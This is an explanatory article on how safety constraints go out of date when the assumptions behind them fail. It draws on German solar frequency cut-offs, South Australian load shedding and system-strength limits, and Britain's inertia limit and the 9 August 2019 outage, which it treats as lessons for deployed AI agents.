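# When a deployed agent's safety constraints go out of date: evidence from power-grid stability limits

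## What does it mean for a safety constraint to go out of date?

Power grids, chemical plants, aircraft and AI agents all operate under safety constraints, which are limits that someone wrote down in advance and that the system must respect while it runs. A constraint might be a threshold, a relay setting or a list of forbidden actions. People write these limits with a particular environment in mind. If the environment changes and the limit does not, the limit may stop protecting people or start forbidding safe behavior.

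Germany's electricity grid provides a clear example of a safety constraint going out of date. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz (Hz) to 50.2 Hz. Solar then supplied a negligible share of Germany's electricity, so losing it suddenly would hardly have mattered. By 2012, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys, the country had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, some 70% of it on the low-voltage network, in a European grid designed to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW. The German economics ministry, BMWi, reported in *Grid-related ancillary services* that the rule could disconnect about 9 GW of solar at once; Döring's worst case was 14 GW. The danger grew because people installed more solar panels while the rule stayed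 the same.

### Goal, constraint and assumption

Engineers had a good reason to introduce cut-offs of this kind. A fault can separate part of the local network from the main grid, and generators inside that part may then keep wires live that ought to be dead. Abnormal frequency is one sign of such a separation, so engineers fitted small generators with loss-of-mains protection, a relay that disconnects the generator when it detects signs that its part of the network has separated. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, gave people's safety as the reason for this protection in *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security*. It also pointed out that a single threshold shared by a great many units can endanger the whole interconnected system.

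The safety goal is the outcome people want, here a network that neither injures anyone nor collapses. The constraint is the limit meant to secure that outcome, here a rule that generators disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Whether the constraint serves the goal depends on assumptions about the environment, in this case that the generators sharing the threshold produce too little power to threaten the network if they all disconnect at once.

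Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a precise account of this join. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In their vocabulary, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses for students, a requirement expresses what the customer desires, a specification is something a machine can directly implement, and domain assumptions describe the environment as it is regardless of the machine. The specification delivers the requirement only with the assumptions' help. In the terms used here:

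constraint ∧ assumptions ⇒ safety goal

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "guarantees".

In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set out. The controller cannot observe what the driver wants, so its specification has it release the brake when the motor speeds up. This assumes that the motor speeds up only when the driver is setting out. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that follows its specification exactly could release the brake of a parked car.

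Some assumptions are more likely than others to become false as the world changes. Laws of nature always hold, but van Lamsweerde's "domain hypotheses" (for instance, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°) depend on circumstances, and expectations about drivers depend on how drivers behave. On the German grid, for example, the number of solar panels changed between 2006 and 2012 while the physics stayed the same.

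A **stale constraint** is one whose text is unchanged but which no longer tracks its safety goal, because an assumption behind it has become false. **Specification drift** is the process by which a constraint becomes stale as the environment changes. Not every change makes a constraint stale. For example, a limit that never depended on the amount of solar power can still track its goal however much solar power is added. Because staleness depends on the world as well as the text, nobody can detect it by reading the text alone. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about formal safety proofs. A proof derives a property from a list of assumptions, and the derivation stays valid, but nobody is justified in applying it to the world once the assumptions fail there. The paper therefore recommends that engineers maintain the assumptions along with the proof.

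An out-of-date constraint can be hard to repair. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) studies specifications written in a logical format that pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees by the system. When behaviour in deployment violates the assumptions, the task is to find a new specification that the system can still fulfil and that preserves as much of the original intent as possible. Several repairs may qualify, and in some cases there is no basis for choosing between them until the designers state their priorities.

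In software development, "drift" also describes programs that move away from their written specifications because developers change the code and put off updating the document (*The Spec Growth Engine*, 2026). *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports the same decay from interviews with practitioners. Specification drift, as the term is used here, can happen without anyone editing the system. It is closer to what *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for language-model agents, calls environmental drift, in which tools and data formats change around a skill until its built-in assumptions are false.

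### Too loose and too tight

An out-of-date constraint is too loose when the system meets it and harm still follows. German solar inverters that disconnected at 50.2 Hz would have fully complied with the rules, and by disconnecting they would have threatened the grid. This was a realistic risk, since Döring notes that the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006, before there was much solar power to lose.

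A stale constraint is too tight when it forbids actions that have become safe. For example, grid operators can require a certain number of conventional power stations to stay on because their spinning machinery steadies the frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains that this raises costs because more stations run at part load, where they burn fuel less efficiently, and the operator may have to turn away wind and solar power. If something else could steady the frequency just as well, the requirement adds these costs without making the grid more stable.

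An overly tight constraint can make a system less safe as well as more expensive to run. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, three solar and renewable-energy associations said that the rules in force had barred renewable plants from helping to control the grid's voltage. Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, pv Europe reported. The associations have an interest in saying this, but ENTSO-E's final investigation also recommended that solar plants take part in voltage control, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Until then, the plants had followed a fixed factor. The investigators found no single cause, so the case does not show that a different rule would have prevented the blackout. It does suggest how restricting one class of equipment can deprive an operator of help in an emergency.

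### Failures that resemble staleness

Some accidents under a written limit are not cases of drift, and these need different remedies. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the harm would have happened even with perfect compliance.

In 1984, a release of methyl isocyanate at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, caused one of the worst industrial accidents ever. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) lists rules that the plant's staff did not follow, such as never filling the tanks beyond half their volume, using safety equipment for hazardous operations, and keeping the refrigeration unit running. Nothing in that account suggests that the rules had gone out of date, so updating them probably would not have helped. When the refrigeration was turned off, the threshold for the high-temperature alarm was also raised to match,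 which eliminated the early warning. Changing a limit can therefore make it worse if whoever changes it fits it to the current state of the plant and loses sight of the goal.

A constraint is also still valid if obeying it would keep the system safe but the agent's learned policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, has degraded. Machine-learning researchers call it data drift when the inputs change over time and concept drift when the relation between inputs and desired outputs changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses both terms for systems that pass their tests at one date and deteriorate later. Suppose a self-driving car must stay 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and a new kind of glare makes it misjudge distances. It now drives too close, but 30 metres is still the right distance, so the car needs better sensing or retraining rather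 than a new limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, draws a similar distinction between an agent that satisfies an obsolete constraint and one that has the right constraint but cannot adapt to it fast enough.

If harm would follow even from perfect compliance, the constraint is at fault, and its assumption was either false from the start or became false later. Leveson cites the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, where the assumed likelihood of trouble was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two events occurred in the first 52,000. That estimate was wrong from the start. As an example of an assumption that became false later, Leveson describes an air traffic control system whose airspace grows more crowded than its designers considered. The handbrake controller could be either case, depending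 on whether the car had an air conditioner when the engineers wrote the specification.

A rule that went out of date can be hard to distinguish from one that was defective from the start. The German rule went out of date by the definition above, because the assumption it relied on was true in 2006 and false six years later. But one could fairly argue that its drafting was already defective in 2006, because it did not limit how many generators could share the threshold even though people expected solar power to grow. The distinction matters less to someone running the system than to a historian, and Leveson would have safety managers look both for assumptions that were always false and for those that became false. Standard hazard analysis does not do this by itself. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026), a study of road safety, observes that such analysis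 can reveal what might go wrong but does not guarantee that its assumptions will stay valid after deployment.

### Frequency, inertia and the first second

Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, so the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. In most of the United States, automatic switches start to cut customers off at 59.5 cycles a second, less than 1% below normal, to save the rest of the system. If that does not restore the balance, they cut off more customers, and in the extreme case the entire grid shuts down.

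How fast the frequency falls depends on what kind of generator is running. A synchronous generator, the type in most coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations, turns in step with the grid's alternating voltage. Its spinning mass stores energy, which provides the grid's inertia, measured in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s, or gigawatt-seconds in American sources). When another station fails, the generator releases some of that energy immediately, without a sensor or instruction, and does so equally at full or partial output. Denholm and colleagues take a grid of thirty 1,000-megawatt (MW) stations and remove one. Each of the other 29 supplies an extra 34 MW from its rotation, using a little under 1% of its stored energy in the first second. This slows the fall in frequency while slower machinery opens steam and water valves. In their example, the valves begin to add power after about half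 a second and take about three seconds to stop the fall.

Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current to match the grid's. A wind turbine spins, but because it usually connects through an inverter, its rotation is not tied to the grid's frequency. An inverter contributes no inertia by nature. Its response in the first second after a failure depends on its software and on whether it has power to spare. It may carry on as before, raise its output within a fraction of a second, or disconnect, as the German solar plants did at 50.2 Hz. Denholm and colleagues stress that replacing spinning generators with inverters reduces the grid's inertia but may also reduce how much it needs, because inverters can respond many times faster than valves if they are programmed to.

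The rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) immediately after a loss follows from the stored energy:

RoCoF = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × E)

Here ΔP is the lost power in gigawatts, f₀ is the nominal frequency in hertz (50 or 60), E is the energy stored in the machines still running, in GVA.s, and the result is in hertz per second. The denominator includes a 2 because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy slows by about 0.5%. For the thirty-station grid, with 115 GVA.s left after the failure, the formula gives (1 × 60) / (2 × 115), or 0.26 Hz per second.

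Suppose an island grid runs at 50 Hz. Its largest station produces 400 MW, the grid begins disconnecting customers automatically at 49.0 Hz, and its reserves take two seconds to replace a lost station. If the largest station fails and the surviving machines have 20 GVA.s of inertia, the frequency initially falls at (0.4 × 50) / (2 × 20) = 0.5 Hz per second. At a constant rate, it reaches 49.0 Hz after two seconds, just as the reserves take over. The operator therefore sets a minimum inertia requirement that enough machines always be running to leave 20 GVA.s after the loss.

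Some years later the island opens a cable that imports 800 MW. If the cable fails with 20 GVA.s on the system, the frequency falls at 1 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz after one second, before the reserves can act. Customers lose power even though the operator has met the requirement. Suppose the island had instead bought batteries able to deliver 400 MW within half a second. Even with 10 GVA.s, half the required amount, losing the largest station would lower the frequency only to 49.5 Hz before the batteries restored the balance. To meet the requirement, the operator would have to burn fuel running machines that the island does not need. The unchanged requirement of 20 GVA.s is too low in the first case and higher than necessary in the second because it was based on unstated assumptions about the size of the largest loss and the speed of the response.

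The Nordic grid operators set a minimum frequency but no minimum inertia. According to the Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), the frequency must stay at or above 49.0 Hz after the largest single loss they plan for, currently a 1,450 MW nuclear unit. With inertia at 100 GVA.s, which is very low for that region, the formula gives an initial fall of about 0.36 Hz per second. Their simulations show that roughly 300 MW of fast reserve is then enough, and they buy more than that to allow for errors in the model and the forecast. They concluded that they needed no minimum inertia requirement for the next two years. This approach also rests on assumptions, because it relies on a model of how the reserves behave, and they expect the system's stability to come under strain at around 90 GVA.s. Britain chose a written inertia limit, which is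 discussed later.

### The operator as an agent

A grid operator is made up of people and software, but its work is much like that of a deployed AI agent. BMWi describes the task as monitoring the network, with all its connected generators and loads, and intervening where necessary. The Nordic operators have estimated their inertia in real time since 2015, and they forecast it a week ahead to decide how much fast reserve to buy. They observe and act in a continuous cycle, under limits set in advance. Leveson treats safety in general as this type of problem, in which controls have to keep a working process within its constraints despite disturbances. Tomashevskiy starts from a similar view of learning agents, in which a goal such as avoiding collisions may stay the same while the concrete constraints that serve it have to change with the conditions. This similarity makes grids worth studying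 as evidence about agents, and later sections test how far it holds.

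## How did inverter-based generation break the assumptions behind grid limits?

Wind, solar and batteries differ from the power stations they replace in more than their lack of inertia. Many are small units on customers' roofs, and most have electronics that follow the grid's voltage instead of helping to create it. Germany's cut-off rule became dangerous because there were so many small units. Disconnecting customers in an emergency can now make a power shortage worse, because it also disconnects the generation on their roofs. And because most of the new units only follow the voltage, Australian operators had to start specifying a service that older power stations had always supplied without being required to.

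### A cut-off shared by too many generators

Frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use, so a single solar plant could reasonably disconnect at 50.2 Hz, but in Germany too many would have done so at the same moment. Suppose a fault leaves the European grid with a 2 GW surplus on a sunny afternoon, and the frequency climbs to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of German solar power then switches off, the surplus becomes a 7 GW shortage. Reserves can cover 3 GW of that, and the remaining 4 GW shortage pulls the frequency down. Wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and other generators shared a disconnection threshold of 49.5 Hz. BMWi put the capacity that would disconnect there at 27 GW, so one cut-off could have set off the other.

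An inspector checking the solar plants one at a time would have found nothing wrong. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, the grid-technology forum of the German electrical engineering association VDE, put the number of plants that needed new settings at about 315,000, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. The average plant was therefore about 29 kilowatts (kW), and losing one would have made no measurable difference to the continental grid's frequency. About 105,000 plants would have had to be lost to use up the 3 GW reserve.

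FNN considered several fixes. One was to have plants reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. The rules for new plants took this approach, with the reduction running from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz, according to a VDE FNN press release. Output falls by 40% of its starting value for each hertz, so at 50.3 Hz a fleet producing 9 GW would shed 0.36 GW instead of all of it. Another option was to keep the abrupt cut-off but give different types of inverter different thresholds, so only a fraction of the plants would respond at any one frequency. In both designs the plants no longer all disconnect together, but each still disconnects if the frequency strays far enough, which preserves some of the original protection against live wires.

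In 2012, a German government ordinance required grid operators to carry out and pay for the retrofit, and plant owners to cooperate. FNN had recommended new settings for plants above 10 kW that had started up since September 2005, which excluded the small systems on single-family houses. Hundreds of thousands of plants still needed their settings changed. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) describes delays to some 90,000 mid-sized plants that were due by May. Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed the number of parties involved, since each job could need a network operator, an owner, an installer and an inverter manufacturer. In December 2014, the cabinet extended the ordinance to about 21,000 more facilities to address the 49.5 Hz threshold.

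US standards also favored disconnection. The 2003 version of IEEE 1547, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard for connecting small generators to local networks, required a generator of 30 kW or less to disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the frequency rose above 60.5 Hz or fell below 59.3 Hz. It also required disconnection within two seconds if the voltage dropped below 88% of normal, and faster if it dropped below half. When such generators were rare, these settings protected the local network with almost no harm to the wider one. The settings are poorly suited to a grid with many small generators, because these would disconnect at 59.3 Hz, just after most American grids had begun cutting customers off at 59.5 Hz.

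The 2018 version kept the same safety goal but nearly reversed the constraint. It requires ride-through, which means staying connected and operating through a brief disturbance. A generator must now keep running for up to 299 seconds at frequencies between 57.0 and 58.8 Hz, where the earlier version required the smallest units to disconnect almost at once. A generator must still disconnect when its part of the network has separated from the grid, but a modest change in frequency no longer counts as sufficient evidence of separation. The new version applies only to new equipment, so an inverter installed under the old one keeps its old settings until somebody changes them.

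Large solar farms on the high-voltage network, which IEEE 1547 does not cover, can also disconnect together. *A Review of System Strength and Inertia in Renewable-Energy-Dominated Grids* (2025) describes a short circuit near Odessa, Texas, in June 2022, after which more than 1.7 GW of inverter-based generation in the area disconnected unexpectedly. Protection settings at the plants accounted for 84% of the loss. A similar event had happened at the same location about a year earlier.

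### An emergency measure that can work backwards

Under-frequency load shedding automatically disconnects customers when the grid's frequency is low. Engineers choose in advance which circuits the relays will disconnect. These are often feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a neighborhood. The scheme assumes that a feeder takes power from the grid, so that disconnecting it reduces the power shortage.

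Rooftop solar can make that assumption false. The relief that the grid gets from disconnecting a feeder is

relief = demand on the feeder − solar output on the feeder

A feeder might serve customers who use 10 MW and have rooftop solar panels that can produce 12 MW at midday. At night, disconnecting the feeder cuts demand on the grid by 10 MW. At midday the feeder is exporting 2 MW, so disconnecting it removes 2 MW of supply from a grid that is already short. Its customers also lose power, because rooftop inverters normally shut down when the line goes dead. If the grid is short by 100 MW and the relays disconnect ten such feeders, they eliminate the shortfall at night but increase it to 120 MW at midday.

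| Solar output on each feeder | Relief from each feeder | Shortage after disconnecting ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 10 MW | 0 MW |
| 5 MW | 5 MW | 50 MW |
| 10 MW | 0 MW | 100 MW |
| 12 MW | −2 MW | 120 MW |

In the last row, the frequency falls faster after the relays act. That triggers the next group of relays, and if their feeders are exporting too, the shortage grows again. The scheme becomes less effective well before this point, though. With 5 MW of solar power on each feeder, it provides half the intended relief, and inspecting the relay or its settings would not reveal this.

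Some rooftop inverters also disconnect automatically as the frequency drops. South Australia loses about 10–15% of its rooftop solar output this way before the scheme cuts off any customers, according to *Heywood UFLS constraints* (2020) from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the country's eastern and southern states. On the example feeder, this removes 1.2–1.8 MW of solar output and reduces the feeder's export to 0.2–0.8 MW. The shortage has therefore already grown by the time the scheme disconnects the feeder, which removes the remaining export.

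South Australia depends heavily on this measure because it has few links to its neighbors, the main one being the Heywood Interconnector to Victoria. If that line fails while the state is importing power, the state must balance its own supply and demand within seconds. *Distributed PV Integration*, from ESIG, an American association of grid engineers, describes load shedding as the main defense in that situation. It adds that unplanned separations had occurred about once every two years over the previous decade, and that one could black out the whole state if too little demand were left to shed.

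In response, the network companies and AEMO are adding new blocks of demand to the scheme, as ESIG reports, and they limit imports over the interconnector when the scheme would be too weak to cope with losing it. They also began fitting relays that check which way the power is flowing. The South Australian Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021) requires such relays to measure the direction of flow at least once every five minutes and to disconnect a circuit only if it is taking power from the grid.

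In the terms of the previous section, this repair moved an assumption into the constraint. The old rule disconnected a feeder whenever the frequency was low, on the assumption that the feeder was consuming power. The new rule disconnects a feeder only when the frequency is low and the feeder is consuming power. This stops the scheme from doing harm but does not restore the protection it once gave. A feeder that used to contribute 10 MW at midday contributes nothing when its relay is blocked, so the operators still needed extra demand and import limits.

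How much protection they can recover depends on where they put the relays. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* lists a 2023 study of the options in Victoria: relays on 66-kilovolt lines, on the 22-kilovolt lines they supply, or in individual customers' meters. Suppose a 66-kilovolt line supplies the example feeder and a second one with 10 MW of demand and 4 MW of solar output. Disconnecting the 66-kilovolt line reduces demand on the grid by 4 MW. Disconnecting only the second feeder reduces it by 6 MW and leaves the example feeder's customers with power. Relays in meters could in principle reduce it further by disconnecting only the households that are drawing power from the grid at that moment.

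### A service that nobody had specified

Short circuits are routine on power networks, for instance when lightning strikes a line. Voltage collapses nearby until switches isolate the fault, and other equipment has to withstand the low voltage until then. How well it does so depends on system strength, which AEMO's *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025) defines as the ability to maintain and control the voltage waveform at any location, in normal operation and after a disturbance.

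A synchronous generator provides system strength because of how it is built. When a short circuit occurs, it pushes a large current into the network, which helps hold up the voltage. It typically supplies three to five times as much of this current as inverter-based generation. This figure comes from AEMO and is cited in *System Security Market Frameworks Review* (2016), a submission by South Australia's Department of State Development. Most inverters contribute little system strength but need it to operate, because they measure the grid's waveform and inject current in step with it. If the waveform becomes too distorted, they can lose track of it and disconnect.

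Engineers use a simple ratio to judge whether a location is strong enough for the inverters connected there:

short-circuit ratio = fault level / capacity of the inverter-based plant

The fault level, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is a measure of how much current the network can deliver into a short circuit at that point. The South Australian submission cites 1.5 to 2.5 as the minimum ratio of fault level to capacity for wind farms. Suppose a location has a fault level of 600 MVA and one wind farm of 200 MW, which gives a ratio of 3. A second wind farm of the same size lowers their combined ratio to 1.5. If a nearby gas-fired power station then closes and the fault level drops to 400 MVA, the ratio falls to 1, which is below the cited minimum and puts the first wind farm at risk even though nothing about it has changed.

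For most of the grid's history, engineers worried mainly about fault levels that were too high, meaning a system that was "too strong", according to *Managing power system fault levels* by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules for the national electricity market. Nobody needed a lower limit while large spinning generators ran all day, because they supplied system strength as a by-product of making electricity (AEMC, *System strength investigation*, 2020). This contribution was "considered a free service in traditional systems", according to the South Australian submission. The AEMC did not publish a rule requiring transmission network owners to maintain a minimum level of system strength until 19 September 2017.

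South Australia could not wait for that rule, because wind and solar power were displacing its gas-fired stations and the whole state had lost power in September 2016. On 2 December 2016 AEMO introduced the first written limit, which required at least two large synchronous generators to be running at all times. Nine months later, on 6 September 2017, after detailed simulations, it replaced this limit with a list of approved combinations, which AEMO's *Update to the 2016 National Transmission Network Development Plan* (2017) sets out. The smallest combinations had four machines, counting each turbine separately. A count of two had proved too crude, because the strength a generator provides depends on its type and location as well as on whether it is running.

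Each combination had a ceiling on the output of wind and solar farms. The ceiling rose as AEMO refined its studies, and rose again after ElectraNet, the company that owns the state's transmission network, installed four synchronous condensers. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine like a generator, but with no turbine driving it, so it supports the voltage without burning fuel. ElectraNet's four also have flywheels, which add inertia. The company got approval in 2019 to spend A$166 million on them, according to *A Review of System Strength and Inertia in Renewable-Energy-Dominated Grids*. The table shows how AEMO's limits for normal conditions changed.

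| Date | Synchronous machines required | Ceiling on inverter-based output |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Approved combinations of at least four generators | 1,200 MW, or 1,700 MW with larger combinations |
| December 2018 | Approved combinations | Mostly 1,295 to 1,460 MW, or 1,870 MW minus imports with larger combinations |
| November 2021 | Two large generators and four condensers | 2,500 MW |
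| August 2025 (assessment) | One large generator and four condensers, if demand exceeds 600 MW | 2,500 MW |

Between 2017 and 2021, the permitted output roughly doubled while the number of generators required fell by half. A ceiling of 1,200 MW would have restricted output far more than necessary in 2021, but allowing 2,500 MW in 2017 would have been dangerous. The figures for 2018 come from AEMO's *Transfer Limit Advice* (2018), and those for 2021 come from AEMO's factsheet *SA operation with minimum 2 synchronous generators* (2021). The new limits took effect on 25 November 2021, according to AEMO's *Operation of Davenport and Robertstown Synchronous Condensers*.

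Even the 2,500 MW ceiling depends on how many condensers are working. AEMO's *Transfer Limit Advice* (2024) lowers it to between 1,900 and 2,000 MW if only two are in service, and to between 1,300 and 1,750 MW if none are. Once AEMO had put the service into a written limit, it had to update that limit regularly. The 2024 document was the 45th version since September 2017, or about one every eight weeks. Some versions only corrected errors or dealt with Victoria, but many others added or removed combinations as new studies came in and as power stations opened and closed.

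The reasons for the limit changed too. In AEMO's *Reduction of Minimum Synchronous Generators in South Australia* (2025), AEMO and ElectraNet asked whether one large generator would now be enough. System strength was no longer an obstacle, because the four condensers supplied enough of it for the same 2,500 MW, or for 2,200 MW if an important part of the network was already out of service. The rule began as a way to secure system strength, but the second generator had also been doing other jobs that were still needed. It helps control the voltage around Adelaide when demand is at or below 600 MW. It can raise its output if clouds reduce solar production while the state is disconnected from neighboring grids. It also helps operators return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of a failure.

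The same assessment identified another service that nobody had specified. Inverters need a steady voltage waveform to follow, which AEMO calls the grid reference. Any synchronous generator can set it when several are running, so operators had "implicitly assumed" that it was available. Simulations indicated that the condensers could sustain it with none of these generators running, even if the state was disconnected from the rest of the grid. AEMO still decided to keep at least one large generator running until either a physical test confirmed this or the state had a second strong link to the rest of the grid.

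That link is Project EnergyConnect, a new line to New South Wales. AEMO was still running at least two large generators when it published the assessment in August 2025, and GHD's *Statement of facts* (2025), a consultancy's report from that December, still described two as the minimum. The most recent statement of the rule is *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026), a letter of 1 June from AEMO's chief executive to the energy regulator. It advises that two large generators must run whenever the state is at risk of separation, so that the grid can cope if rooftop solar output falls over several hours, for example because of cloud. AEMO had no plan to run the grid without any large generators before the line's second stage was in service. It expected to energize that stage in the last quarter of 2026 and to have its full capacity a year later, if conditions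 allowed.

Ireland has a similar rule. According to the 2025 review, its operators keep at least seven conventional units running and cap the share of power from inverters and other non-synchronous sources at 75%. A minimum number of machines is easy to write down and check, but it doesn't specify which of the machines' services the grid needs. The operator has to work that out before it can safely lower the number.

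### Assumptions without exceptions

The German, American and Australian rules all depended on facts that held for almost everything on the grid when engineers wrote the rules. Small generators were too few to matter, even together, feeders consumed power, and large power stations had heavy spinning machines. Because there were almost no exceptions, engineers had little reason to write these facts down as conditions, and nobody is assigned to check a condition that isn't written down. AEMO does list the conditions for South Australia's present limits, such as the number of condensers in service, the level of demand and whether the state is at risk of separation, because each one now varies from day to day.

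## How did Britain's inertia limit stop matching its grid?

For years, Britain's minimum inertia requirement was 140 GVA.s. Much of that inertia was needed because of the loss-of-mains relays on small generators, many of which disconnected if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. As the grid lost inertia, the failure of one large power station could make the frequency change that fast across the country. In August 2019 these relays worsened a power shortage that cut off more than a million customers. The industry later corrected the relays' outdated limit, which left the 140 GVA.s minimum higher than the grid needed.

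### Why small generators had sensitive relays

Before the Energy Act of 1983, running a private generator in parallel with Britain's public supply was almost impossible. The first technical rules for doing so, Engineering Recommendation G59, appeared in 1985. NESO's *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2014), the report of an industry working group, explains why small generators needed loss-of-mains protection. NESO, the National Energy System Operator, runs Britain's grid, as National Grid and then National Grid ESO did before it.

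The main worry was an island, a section of network that stays live after it is separated from the grid. After a fault, automatic switches usually reconnect a local line within 3 to 120 seconds. By then an island's voltage may be out of step with the grid's, and the sudden reconnection can severely damage a spinning generator. An island may also have no connection to earth, because the local high-voltage network is earthed only at the transformer station that feeds it. A fault could then go undetected and endanger anyone nearby.

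A relay at the generator has to detect all this from local measurements. Some relays measure the rate of change of frequency. Generation and demand inside a new island rarely match, so its frequency changes faster than the national grid's normally does. The lowest recommended setting, 0.125 Hz per second, relied on that difference. Other relays detect vector shift, a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. Both types sometimes trip for faults elsewhere on the network. A dedicated signal from the grid's switches would be more reliable, but it often costs too much for a small site.

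False alarms did little harm while there were few small generators and the grid had plenty of inertia. But by the end of 2012, local networks had about 14 GW of generating capacity, roughly 2 GW more than a year earlier, though not all of it had relays of this kind. Wind power and imports were also displacing large synchronous generators, and overnight inertia fell from 2010 onwards, according to the working group's records.

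On 28 September 2012, a cable importing 1,000 MW failed. Over half a second, the frequency changed at an average rate of between 0.116 and 0.168 Hz per second, depending on where engineers measured it. In some places, an ordinary failure had already made the frequency change faster than the rate that was supposed to indicate an island.

### How much inertia the relays required

The formula for RoCoF can be rearranged to give the largest loss that the grid can suffer before the relays trip:

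ΔP = (2 × E × RoCoF) / f₀

With 140 GVA.s of inertia left after the failure, a loss of (2 × 140 × 0.125) / 50 = 0.7 GW, or 700 MW, would make the frequency change at the threshold rate of 0.125 Hz per second. This is just enough to cover the loss of a 660 MW generator, a common size on the British grid according to the working group.

| Inertia left after the loss | Loss that causes 0.125 Hz per second | Loss that causes 0.5 Hz per second |
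|---|---|---|
| 350 GVA.s | 1,750 MW | 7,000 MW |
| 210 GVA.s | 1,050 MW | 4,200 MW |
| 140 GVA.s | 700 MW | 2,800 MW |
| 90 GVA.s | 450 MW | 1,800 MW |

In 2019, the largest single loss the operator normally planned for was 1,260 MW, the full output of the Sizewell nuclear station. By the same formula, the grid needed 252 GVA.s of inertia to lose Sizewell without the rate of frequency change reaching 0.125 Hz per second. With less inertia, the loss could start a cascade in which relays disconnect small generators, which adds to the shortage and makes the frequency fall faster.

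The 140 GVA.s floor could not prevent this by itself. When the largest possible loss was too big for the inertia available, the operator paid for extra synchronous generators to run or paid the largest sources of power to produce less. The relays therefore determined how the whole system ran. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) describes their threshold as the practical limit on how fast Britain's frequency could change.

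A higher threshold greatly reduces the inertia required. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) starts from a future largest loss of 1,800 MW and a maximum rate of 0.5 Hz per second:

E = (1.8 × 50) / (2 × 0.5) = 90 GVA.s

The failure also removes about 12 GVA.s of the unit's own inertia, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s beforehand to have 90 GVA.s left. With a limit of 0.125 Hz per second, the same loss would require 360 GVA.s to remain afterwards, four times as much.

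### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The fault was routine, and the line's protection cleared it in less than a tenth of a second. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) counts 2,106 lightning strikes across the British mainland in the two hours before 17:00.

Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, describes the generation lost within about a second of the lightning strike. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm reduced its output by 737 MW, a steam turbine producing 244 MW shut down at the Little Barford gas-fired power station, and vector-shift relays disconnected about 150 MW of small generators. The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, and RoCoF relays disconnected another 350 to 430 MW. The total loss was about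 1,500 MW, but the operator had reserves to cover only 1,000 MW.

The reserves halted the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and the frequency began to recover. About a minute after the strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 MW. The frequency dropped again, and more small generators disconnected at 49 Hz. When it fell below 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the strike, load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers. The frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes. The railways took longer, because 29 trains had shut down automatically below 49 Hz and 22 of them needed a technician to restart.

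Outdated relay settings explain only some of these losses.

| Source of the loss | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsea 1 | 737 MW | Wind-turbine controllers that reacted wrongly to a voltage disturbance |
| Little Barford, in three stages | 641 MW | Conflicting speed readings, then high steam pressure |
| Small generators with RoCoF relays | 350–430 MW | The old 0.125 Hz per second setting |
| Small generators with vector-shift relays | About 150 MW | A method that the rules had barred for new sites since February 2018 |
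| Small generators at 49 Hz | About 200 MW net | Possibly settings that owners should already have changed |
| Small generators, gradual loss | About 100 MW | Unknown |
| Small generators during load shedding | About 550 MW | Probably disconnected along with the customers on their circuits |

Equipment failed at Hornsea 1 and Little Barford. National rules required both sites to keep operating through a fault of this kind, and that requirement was still sound. Hornsea's owner installed a software update the next day to correct the turbine controllers.

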